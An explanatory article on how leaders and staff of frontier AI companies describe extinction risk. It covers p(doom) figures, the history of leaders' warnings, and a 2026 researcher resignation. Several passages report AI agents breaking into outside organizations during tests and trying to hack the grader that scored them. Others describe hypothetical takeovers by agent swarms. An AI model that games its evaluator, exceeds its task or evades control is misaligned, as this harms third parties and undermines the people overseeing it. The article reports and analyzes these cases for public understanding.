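# Fear of advanced AI inside AI companies: what leaders say, what they gain by saying it, and who believes them

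## Who in the AI industry says its own technology is dangerous, and who does not?

Several people who run the leading artificial intelligence companies say publicly that the technology they build could kill or permanently disempower humanity. They also raise money on its promise, sell it to hundreds of millions of users and compete to improve it. Executives at other large technology companies, some of which profit just as much from AI, think the danger is exaggerated. The argument is more than a decade old, but it reached a mass audience only in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. The warning drew 142 million views on the social network X, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*.

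People who argue about these warnings often confuse three questions: whether the executives are really afraid, whether saying so helps their companies, and whether the fear guides what the companies do. An executive may be afraid and also profit from saying so, and neither fact is enough to predict how the company will behave.

### The companies

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyze and plan across many subjects. The main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which makes Grok and now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Microsoft and Nvidia also matter to the debate. Microsoft builds its own models and sells AI throughout its software, and Nvidia designs most of the chips that the other companies use for training.

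At the end of 2026 these companies are still competing hard for customers and capital. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. OpenAI also plans a share offering, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune's editor that the timing was poor given the safety concerns and that it would not happen before 2027 (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). Google's Gemini had passed 950 million monthly users by August (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*). Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google and Meta can also fund AI from their advertising businesses.

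### Extinction, misalignment, misuse and present harms

Extinction risk means the chance that AI kills all humans or permanently takes away their control over their future. The term therefore covers a future in which everyone survives but nobody can overrule the machines.

One of the two main routes to such an outcome is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Engineers train a modern model by rewarding good results rather than programming its aims directly, and it may learn to get the reward in ways nobody wanted. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives an example from the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of the startup Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their assignment and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their work.

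The other route is misuse, in which someone uses an obedient system to do something terrible. According to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies. The two problems need different remedies. Making a model perfectly obedient would not stop a terrorist from using it, and a model that has picked up the wrong aims would still have them however carefully the company vetted its customers.

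People can worry about future AI systems without believing that current ones could end the world. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that experts generally think today's systems are not capable of it. An AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Those who worry most point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next, stronger AI, because it could shorten the time available to notice a problem and fix it.

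Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as fraud, discrimination, lost jobs or pollution from data centers. Until September 2026, these had driven most of the American backlash against the industry. Axios lists jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers as causes. Concerns about present harms and extinction risk overlap. An AI-assisted break-in is a present harm, and people who fear extinction also treat it as evidence of what stronger systems might do.

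### Why a p(doom) is not a measurement

Insiders often express their view as p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. According to Shontell, Musk's estimate has ranged from 10% to 20%, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's from 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said 10% to 20% in August 2026. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%.

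A p(doom) is not based on an observed frequency. An insurer can put the chance of a house fire at 1% a year by counting houses and fires, but nobody can count civilizations that built superhuman AI. Scribner states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Hinton gave CNN his own range, but said that anyone who offers such a figure "is really just making a wild guess."

The figures also cover different outcomes and time periods. Some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of control over society. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* records Hinton telling the Financial Times in February 2024 that he saw a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years. Anthropic's head of alignment science put his own odds above 10% within a decade. Spread evenly, a 10% risk is about 0.5% a year over two decades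 and about 1% a year over one, so two people who both say 10% can differ twofold on the annual risk. The ranges quoted for Musk and Amodei have no end date.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends on how companies build AI systems and how societies govern them. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a p(doom) estimate reflects guesses about engineers, rivals and governments as well as machines. Two people who agree on every technical point could still give different numbers because one trusts politicians more.

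Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked experts how likely AI was to cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies carried on as they were. The average estimates ranged from 12.8% for harm through false information to 21.5% for harm through dangerous AI capabilities. Averaging reduces the effect of eccentric answers, but the results are still opinions, and the survey's definition of catastrophe was broader than extinction. A p(doom) does show how seriously a person claims to take the danger. An executive who says 20% and keeps building should explain why, whether or not 20% is accurate.

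### The leaders who warn

By the end of 2024, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction, and so had Musk. The heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, all much larger businesses than OpenAI or Anthropic, dismissed the idea or talked about AI's benefits. Two years later this division mostly holds, although Microsoft's position is less clear and the warnings are far more specific.

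Amodei gives the most detailed warnings. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January essay, Amodei (2026) rejected "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious style of thinking about risk. The passages reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* are still alarming. He worried most about biology, where he saw a serious risk of an attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". He also named AI companies themselves as a danger, since they could use their products to brainwash their customers. By September he was warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He called on the industry to slow down. In an interview published the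 next day, CBS News' *"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks* (2026), he criticized his own industry.

In a post on X, Altman said he worried that humans might lose control of AI, or that AI might concentrate enormous power in one person, company or country (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). An AI that never disobeys would prevent the first outcome, but the wrong people could use it to bring about the second, which is presumably why Altman speaks of a "narrow middle path" between them. He also told Shontell that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he had to pause or stop development, though that promise has not yet been tested.

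Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, is the calmest of the four. In August 2026 he stepped down as its CEO and became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the restructuring followed model delays and a string of departures. The month before, he had written that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, was "probably only a few short years away". TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* described the essay as just as enthusiastic as his earlier ones, but more nervous. At a summit in Dublin on October 14, he called the year's AI break-ins "early warning shots". He said today's systems are too weak to cause major damage, but worse incidents could come within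 a year or two if security does not catch up, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reported that he also asked for a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities.

Musk has warned about AI for longer than any of the other leaders, but he now says less that is new. In his most recent notable statement, in September 2026, he responded favorably to Amodei's proposal for a slower pace. Hassabis did the same, saying that the details needed work but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). For a few days, the heads or founders of four rival companies publicly expressed roughly the same worry.

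### The leaders who play the danger down

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, was not among them. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical". In April 2024 he was more careful, and said that nothing the field would work on in the following year came close to posing such risks. In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he acknowledged that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns, but the rest of the letter was about its benefits to people. His public position had moved slightly toward concern since 2016, but he stopped well short of forecasting catastrophe.

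Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the New Yorker in November 2023 that he had never worried about AI, which he compared to a microwave oven. At a Paris technology fair in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, including its dangers and its effect on jobs. Huang has a commercial interest in this view, since any slowdown in training would reduce Nvidia's sales. But Amodei and Altman also have sales to lose, so commercial interest alone cannot explain who warns about AI and who does not.

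Yann LeCun differs in that he makes a scientific argument. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. He has since founded his own company, AMI Labs. Scribner quotes him as saying that any estimate of p(doom) is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In a 2018 interview that AI Impacts quotes, he argued that the desire to take over the world is correlated with testosterone, not intelligence. On this view, a very intelligent machine would have no drive to dominate unless someone built one in.

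Hinton answers that no such drive is necessary. He argued in May 2023 that a system able to set its own intermediate goals will soon find that gaining more control helps with almost any task people give it. The two men disagree about whether seeking power requires its own motive or follows from competence at almost any task. The Hugging Face break-in gives Hinton's side some support, since agents pursuing only a good score targeted the grader. But that is far from a machine seeking control of the world, and some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the safeguards in those tests.

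### Microsoft

Microsoft's leaders fit neither group. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, or arriving fast. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies that announce they have reached AGI are engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that global economic growth would be a better test. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now leads Microsoft's work on AI models, sounds much closer to the people who warn of danger. In a November 2025 essay, he asked how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers, and wrote that he had met nobody with a reassuring answer. He then announced that Microsoft would build a "humanist superintelligence", limited in scope and under human control.

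Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, spoke at the Dublin summit on the same day as Hassabis. According to The News International, he said that rogue AI behavior had made 2026 a "sobering year", told his industry to get over its aversion to regulation, and called for "safety brakes" that would let people slow or shut off AI systems, especially those running critical infrastructure. He did not forecast extinction. Microsoft's leaders treat dangerous AI as a problem of engineering and law, much as makers of elevators or aircraft treat the dangers of their products, and they leave open how bad the worst case could be.

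### Four kinds of statement

AI executives make at least four kinds of statement, and each needs a different test, but newspapers tend to report them all as a "warning about AI".

Forecasts that AI will cause human extinction are about systems that do not yet exist. Listeners have to judge these forecasts by the speaker's argument and behavior, because disproving them may take decades and nobody would survive to confirm them.

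Forecasts of job losses are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe, and a person can believe either without believing the other. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Employment statistics should show by 2031 whether he was roughly right, though "disrupt" is imprecise. The job forecast also differs commercially, because a prediction that AI will do half of all junior office work describes what customers would be buying.

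A warning about a particular model concerns something that already exists and that outsiders can examine. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, had broken into three other organizations during testing. Days earlier, OpenAI had revealed the Hugging Face intrusion, which involved its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, according to ABC7. So a company may have to report an immediate danger even if its chief executive plays down long-term ones. Amodei's botnet prediction falls between such a report and a forecast of extinction, because he extrapolated from a real incident to a stronger system and set a deadline of September 2027.

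Legal disclosures follow rules that the speaker did not choose. A company that offers shares to the American public must file a document called an S-1, which lists risks that could harm the investment. Shareholders can sue if it misleads them or leaves out something important. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include even remote dangers, and equally good reason not to invent facts. A risk's presence on the list is thus weak evidence that anyone at the company worries about it. For this reason, a sentence about catastrophic risk in Anthropic's S-1 should be weighed differently from the same sentence in one of Amodei's essays.

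## When did company leaders start warning about AI, and how have the warnings changed?

As the warnings grew louder in 2026, more people suspected that AI companies had invented them for profit. Some critics think talk of extinction advertises how powerful the product is, and others think it distracts from present harms. The most popular theory is regulatory capture, in which companies cite the danger to obtain rules that shut out smaller rivals. In October, the blogger Scott Alexander replied in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that the leaders had given "the exact same warnings before they had AI companies", and that many had done so before they worked in the industry.

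He argues that nobody invents a belief to sell a product that does not exist, so a fear that came before the company must have another source. But this argument works only if the leaders believed then roughly what they say now and had nothing to gain from it at the time. Enough of the record survives to check both conditions for Amodei, Altman and Musk, and the results differ among the three.

### Amodei before he worked in AI

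Amodei joined a phone call about AI danger in May 2011, although Alexander dates Amodei's first discussion of the subject to October 2013. On the call, Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn whether a small institute that worked on AI danger was useful. Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. In the paraphrased transcript edited by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Amodei answered that "there may or may not be a bomb", and that trying to defuse it might set it off. He thought the institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would most likely not apply at all to what happened.

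That institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Amodei, by then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, spent much of October 27, 2013, debating MIRI's strategy with four other people, including its own Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky expected superhuman AI to destroy humanity unless its designers built it to be safe from the start. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements and a 62-page edited transcript. When Amodei and Yudkowsky disagreed, Amodei was nearly always less worried.

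Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that seems to make people happy but is really pursuing their smiles. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the universe with smiley faces. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI". He said the machine would need a detailed understanding of what makes people happy to produce smiles at all, so it would be odd for its programmers to have given it such a crude goal. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would understand the difference, but its programmers would be mistaken, because smiles and happiness had gone together in every test they ran. Amodei also suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would fail first, because they would misunderstand how the world works.

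Still, Amodei did not dismiss the subject. In the transcript MIRI released, he proposes safeguards, such as limiting how much an AI stores between steps, and says an AI that plans around its users' reactions seems dangerous to him. Alexander is right that Amodei took the problem seriously years before he had anything to sell, but wrong to say he was giving "the exact same warnings." In 2011 and 2013, Amodei was telling people more frightened than he was that they were too sure of themselves.

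### Altman, Musk and the founding of OpenAI

Altman's early statements fit Alexander's description better. In his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He wrote this before OpenAI existed, according to a repost on the forum LessWrong (*Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*), and he has rarely been so blunt since.

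Altman had a financial interest in AI, however. He ran Y Combinator, which invests in startups, and he had recently put money into a company doing "AI safety research", according to Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*. At a conference that year, he predicted that AI would probably end the world, but that "there'll be great companies" before it did. The line was presumably half a joke, but it shows that he was afraid of AI before he had an AI company to run, though he could already expect to make money from AI.

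Musk's best-known early warning dates from 2014, when he called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" (quoted in *Superintelligence FAQ*). He also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, to pass on to researchers working on the danger. This was a large gift for the field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two of the main organizations, at about $1 million a year each. Musk was already rich and famous, but he was not selling AI models, and the gift is better evidence that he was worried than the quote is.

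Musk, Altman and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 and justified it partly by fear. Elektor's *OpenAI* reported Altman saying that AI should be "made freely available to everyone, not a single entity" vastly more powerful than any human. Alexander, who now defends the founders' sincerity, attacked the plan at the time in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a cheap nuclear bomb that explodes if its maker gets any detail wrong. To stop any one country from monopolizing it, the world's elites send building instructions to every household, and within a week explosions destroy both hemispheres. He argued that people who sincerely fear concentrated power may respond by spreading a technology that is dangerous in anyone's hands.

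### Amodei at OpenAI in 2017

Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016. A year later it was still a nonprofit, with about 55 staff and a safety team of two. Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, is an interview with him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Amodei said he could see no reason in principle why AGI could not destroy humanity, and he considered this a "tail risk" worth taking seriously. He rejected MIRI's view that it was the default outcome, and thought it might even be most likely that everything would turn out fine. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke sometimes comes from a barbecue. He also worried that a disturbed individual, an organization or a state might misuse a safe AI. He said he had no interest in getting rich from AGI and was not trying to slow AI down.

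These remarks are much milder than his recent ones, but they do not contradict them. Amodei now puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, so he still thinks it probably will not happen. He had also explained in advance what would make him more worried. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of a talk with him that July, records his view that the danger depended on how AGI arrived. Safety research would probably have time to keep up if AGI required many new breakthroughs, but the risk would be much higher if it took only "extensions of what we have today and a lot of scaling".

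Since then, much of the industry's progress has come from scaling, or training larger models on more data with more chips. Amodei became more alarmed during the same years that he came to have a company to promote, so either the evidence or his interests could explain the change. The 2017 conversation favors the evidence, because he named the condition before he had the company, and it supports his sincerity better than the 2013 debate does.

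In the same podcast, he said he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety in the hurry to build AGI first. He wondered whether new competitors would cooperate, and hoped they would. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. According to the New Yorker account that Alexander quotes, Hedley gave OpenAI's executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" race, perhaps through a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders and now its president, did not see how this would help the company beat its competitors. Hedley remembers him repeatedly asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

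Only Hedley's side of this exchange is on record there, and he told it about nine years later. Brockman acknowledged the danger in public. In June 2018 he told Congress that nobody knew how hard it would be to make AGI act on its operators' values, according to testimony collected by AI Impacts. If both accounts are accurate, he could describe the problem fairly in public while thinking about strategy as a matter of winning. The argument from the early record doesn't address this possibility, because it is about what people believed, not what they did about it.

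### What changed when Amodei had a company

In 2021, Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, lists both AI safety and the windfall profits that powerful AI might bring among its topics. Dario Amodei has had a competing product every time he has warned about AI since then.

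The early record refutes the claim that Amodei, Altman and Musk made up the danger to sell their models. It is less useful for judging Hassabis, because his earliest quotation in AI Impacts' collection is from 2018, eight years after he co-founded DeepMind. In it, he placed himself "in the middle" on extinction risk.

How long leaders have feared AI also doesn't show how they use that fear now. A chief executive can sincerely hold an old fear and still choose when, how loudly and to whom to voice it based on what suits the company. To judge the later warnings, we have to look at what leaders said as their interests changed.

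### The letter and the statement of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the warnings soon reached people who had never heard of MIRI. In January 2023, Altman said the worst case was "lights out for all of us", though he was more worried about accidental misuse in the short term. The same month, Hassabis told Time that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things".

In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk signed it, as did the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but Altman did not. LeCun, then at Meta, called the idea "a new wave of obscurantism" and said he favored regulating products, not research. The labs did not pause, and in July Musk announced a new AI company, xAI.

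Altman told a Senate hearing on May 16 that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and asked for government licensing of the most powerful models. Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, the heads of three rival companies, all signed it. Hinton and Bengio also signed, but LeCun did not.

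Altman signed the statement but not the letter. The letter called for a six-month pause, which would have erased much of OpenAI's lead, while the statement committed its signatories to nothing. There were reasonable grounds for rejecting the pause, including doubts that rivals would observe it, so his choice does not show that he was insincere. But signing the statement is weak evidence of what someone would be willing to give up.

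### The hopeful essays of 2024 and 2025

The next year, the same people emphasized AI's benefits. Altman, who had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, published *The Intelligence Age* on September 23, 2024. It included little more than a sentence or two on the dangers, which he described as "extremely high-stakes challenges." Amodei followed in October with *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he predicted that AI could defeat most diseases and double the human lifespan.

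Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared the two essays closely and found four moves in both. Each author says he is not a prophet but then makes prophecies. Amodei, for example, criticizes AI leaders who talk like a prophet leading people to salvation, then predicts that most mental illness will be cured. Each also presents advanced AI as the next step in history. Altman, for instance, traces history from the Stone Age through the Industrial Age to the Intelligence Age. Each acknowledges a risk but quickly moves past it. And each makes the AI companies seem necessary to a good future without mentioning their competitors, revenue or investors.

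Barkett reasons that if two rivals with such different styles write in the same way, their shared position must be part of the cause. That is plausible, but two essays published within weeks of each other are not enough to establish it. Barkett acknowledges that imitation and market pressure may explain some of the similarity, and that a close reading cannot show whether the essays persuaded readers. The comparison also lacks a control, such as an optimistic essay by a professor with nothing to sell, which might contain the first three moves as well.

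Amodei has explained why he had previously said so little about the benefits of AI. He wanted to "maximize leverage" by concentrating on the risks, and he thought that AI companies that talk about the benefits "can come off like propagandists". He was therefore open about choosing his emphasis for its effect. But he also expected praise of AI to sound like salesmanship, which is a difficulty for critics who think that AI companies use fear as advertising.

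The hopeful phase continued into 2025. Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* in June, and Zuckerberg published a letter on the benefits of superintelligence in July. In an interview that month, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Amodei defended himself against people who called him a doomer.

### What OpenAI wrote about when it wrote about safety

Essays by chief executives are only a small part of what a company publishes. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, looked at OpenAI's language more broadly. They collected 454 documents from December 2015 to July 2025, made up of 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one, and recorded how often each appeared every year. They also read the passages that mentioned ethics. Their counts for the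 website include these:

| Concept | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 13 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 2 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

The counts in the table don't prove that OpenAI became far more worried after ChatGPT made it famous. They are raw totals, which rise whenever a company publishes more, and "safety" covers protecting children from harmful content as well as preventing extinction. "Alignment", the word closest to the problem of AI systems with the wrong aims, became less common between 2022 and 2024 while "safety" grew more than tenfold, so much of the growth probably came from product testing and compliance. The researchers found that the count for "policy" was clearly misleading. The word appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly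 because in machine learning a "policy" is a program's rule for choosing its next action.

Wilfley and colleagues focus more on the bottom row. Only 16 of the 424 web articles mentioned ethics, and 11 of those did so just once. They conclude that OpenAI replaced questions of justice with technical language about safety. They call this ethics-washing, which means using ethical language to protect a reputation and not to constrain what a company does. The counts show which words OpenAI prefers, but they are weaker evidence that it neglects ethical questions, since a company can write about discrimination or lost jobs without using the word "ethics".

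### The warnings of 2026

On January 26, 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words that said AI would "test who we are as a species". Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that Amodei was repeating earlier warnings about biological weapons, loss of control, job losses and concentrated power, sometimes in starker language and with shorter deadlines. Amodei predicted that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years. His remedies were newer. He asked for progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies' profits, and reported that all of Anthropic's co-founders had committed to giving away 80% of their wealth.

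Kahn thought the essay was also "a novella-length marketing message". Amodei repeatedly cited Claude's "constitution", the principles Anthropic wrote for the model, as protection against different dangers, and no competitor could offer the same document. Kahn did not think Amodei was insincere. Anthropic's work to prevent catastrophes also makes its models more reliable, which business customers value, so Amodei can advertise the company while saying what he believes.

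Kahn also checked one of Amodei's earlier deadlines. Early in 2025, Amodei had predicted that AI would take over as much as 90% of programming in six to nine months. This proved largely true at Anthropic, but at most other businesses the share was about 20% to 40%. Amodei seems to have judged the technology's abilities correctly but overestimated how quickly others would use it. That mistake matters a good deal for his forecasts of job losses, but it is less reassuring about his September prediction of a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet, since attackers do not have to wait for slow companies to adopt AI.

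By autumn, Amodei and Hassabis were both citing break-ins that had already happened. In 2013, Amodei had found it implausible that an AI would pursue smiles instead of happiness. Now his main example was the Hugging Face agents' attack on their own grader, a failure much closer to the one Yudkowsky described.

His request had also changed. In 2017 he had been careful to say he was not trying to slow AI down, but in September 2026 he asked the whole industry to do so. A slowdown would require the rival labs to cooperate, as Hedley had proposed to OpenAI's executives nine years earlier, when the company had a few dozen employees and no product the public had heard of.

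## What do employees say, and are executives more afraid in private?

Chief executives speak for their companies, and investors listen to what they say. Employees work with the same unreleased models and have less reason to speak carefully, though they also have shares and careers to protect. They can sometimes report what their bosses say in private. The most famous testimony of this kind came from a man who had worked at Anthropic for four months.

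### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who is 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on projects including GPT-4o and moved to Anthropic in 2026. He announced his resignation on X on September 8, after giving the story to the Wall Street Journal. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself.

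He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, he said, understood the danger but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* summarizes his complaint as that the safety work is inadequate given the pressure around it. He did not call the work at either company fake.

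He was more measured in an interview with Axios the next day (*Scoop*, 2026). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" sooner or later. He also thought the company's "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped it justify pushing ahead.

He also wrote in his posts that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reproduces the passage.

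### The colleagues who agreed with him

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he estimated the chance at above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and was not clearly on track to find one. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

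Hubinger and Coxon used different timeframes. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which is three or four years away. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, and he did not say how much of the risk falls before 2030.

Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is better evidence than his percentage. Any probability of extinction is a guess, but the head of alignment science should know whether his company can align a superintelligence. The remark was also awkward to make while his employer was preparing to sell shares to the public.

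Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a post in his personal capacity that developers have methods to "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but none that can robustly align them. Insofar as a plan exists, he wrote, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models.

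### The case against Coxon

The journalist Karl Bode (2026) stressed in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for "all of four months". He described the talk of extinction as an unsubstantiated claim by people without the experience or credentials to make it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called Coxon a "low-level" employee.

Four months is a short time to learn what a company's leaders privately think. That objection is weaker against his general account of the industry, since he had spent three years at two of its leading companies, and it does not apply to Hubinger. Bode has a stronger point when he says that nobody offered evidence that extinction is close. Even Axios, whose writers think it reckless to ignore the insiders, conceded that the insiders' vague warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise".

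Bode also says Coxon believes that software could soon gain full human-level awareness. The posts quoted by Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, instead predict systems that can "hack anything" and acquire "real power and resources". A machine could do both without being conscious.

### Are executives more afraid in private?

Coxon didn't name any executives or describe any conversations, and Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* points out that nobody can independently verify his claims about private fears. Two other accounts support him. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Axios' reporters said the dozens of people they had talked with inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months sounded increasingly "spooked". But people may speak differently to reporters, even off the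 record, than they do in private.

Some evidence suggests that people at AI companies are not more afraid in private. If Page Hedley remembers correctly, Greg Brockman sounded less worried in OpenAI's private meetings in 2017 than he did before Congress a year later. Coxon's own remark that OpenAI's staff have not absorbed the stakes is also hard to reconcile with widespread hidden fear in the industry.

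His claim is more believable for Anthropic, but Amodei's public estimates are already so high that his private ones could hardly be much worse. Executives could more easily soften their tone than their numbers. Altman used blunt language in 2015 and mild language in 2024. He may have softened his tone in this way, or he may have changed his mind.

Marks's observation that senior staff worry more also has more than one possible explanation. They may worry more because they see more of the unreleased models. But Anthropic's most senior people include founders who were discussing AI disasters years before the company existed, while many later hires may have come for the pay or the research. In that case the difference would come from who joined when, and senior people's fear would be weak evidence about what they have seen at work.

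### "Pacing the Frontier"

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A week before the letter, on July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

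The letter asked Washington to back an international project to build the technology and rules people would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). "Automated" here means that AI systems do the AI research. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explained that the letter asked for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. It did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

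It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By early August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now has his own company, Safe Superintelligence.

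Marks, who signed the letter, says that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the letter's intent. Its text is milder, which probably helped it attract executives. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a supportive statement from OpenAI, in which the company said it believed the world would at some point need to pace AI's advance.

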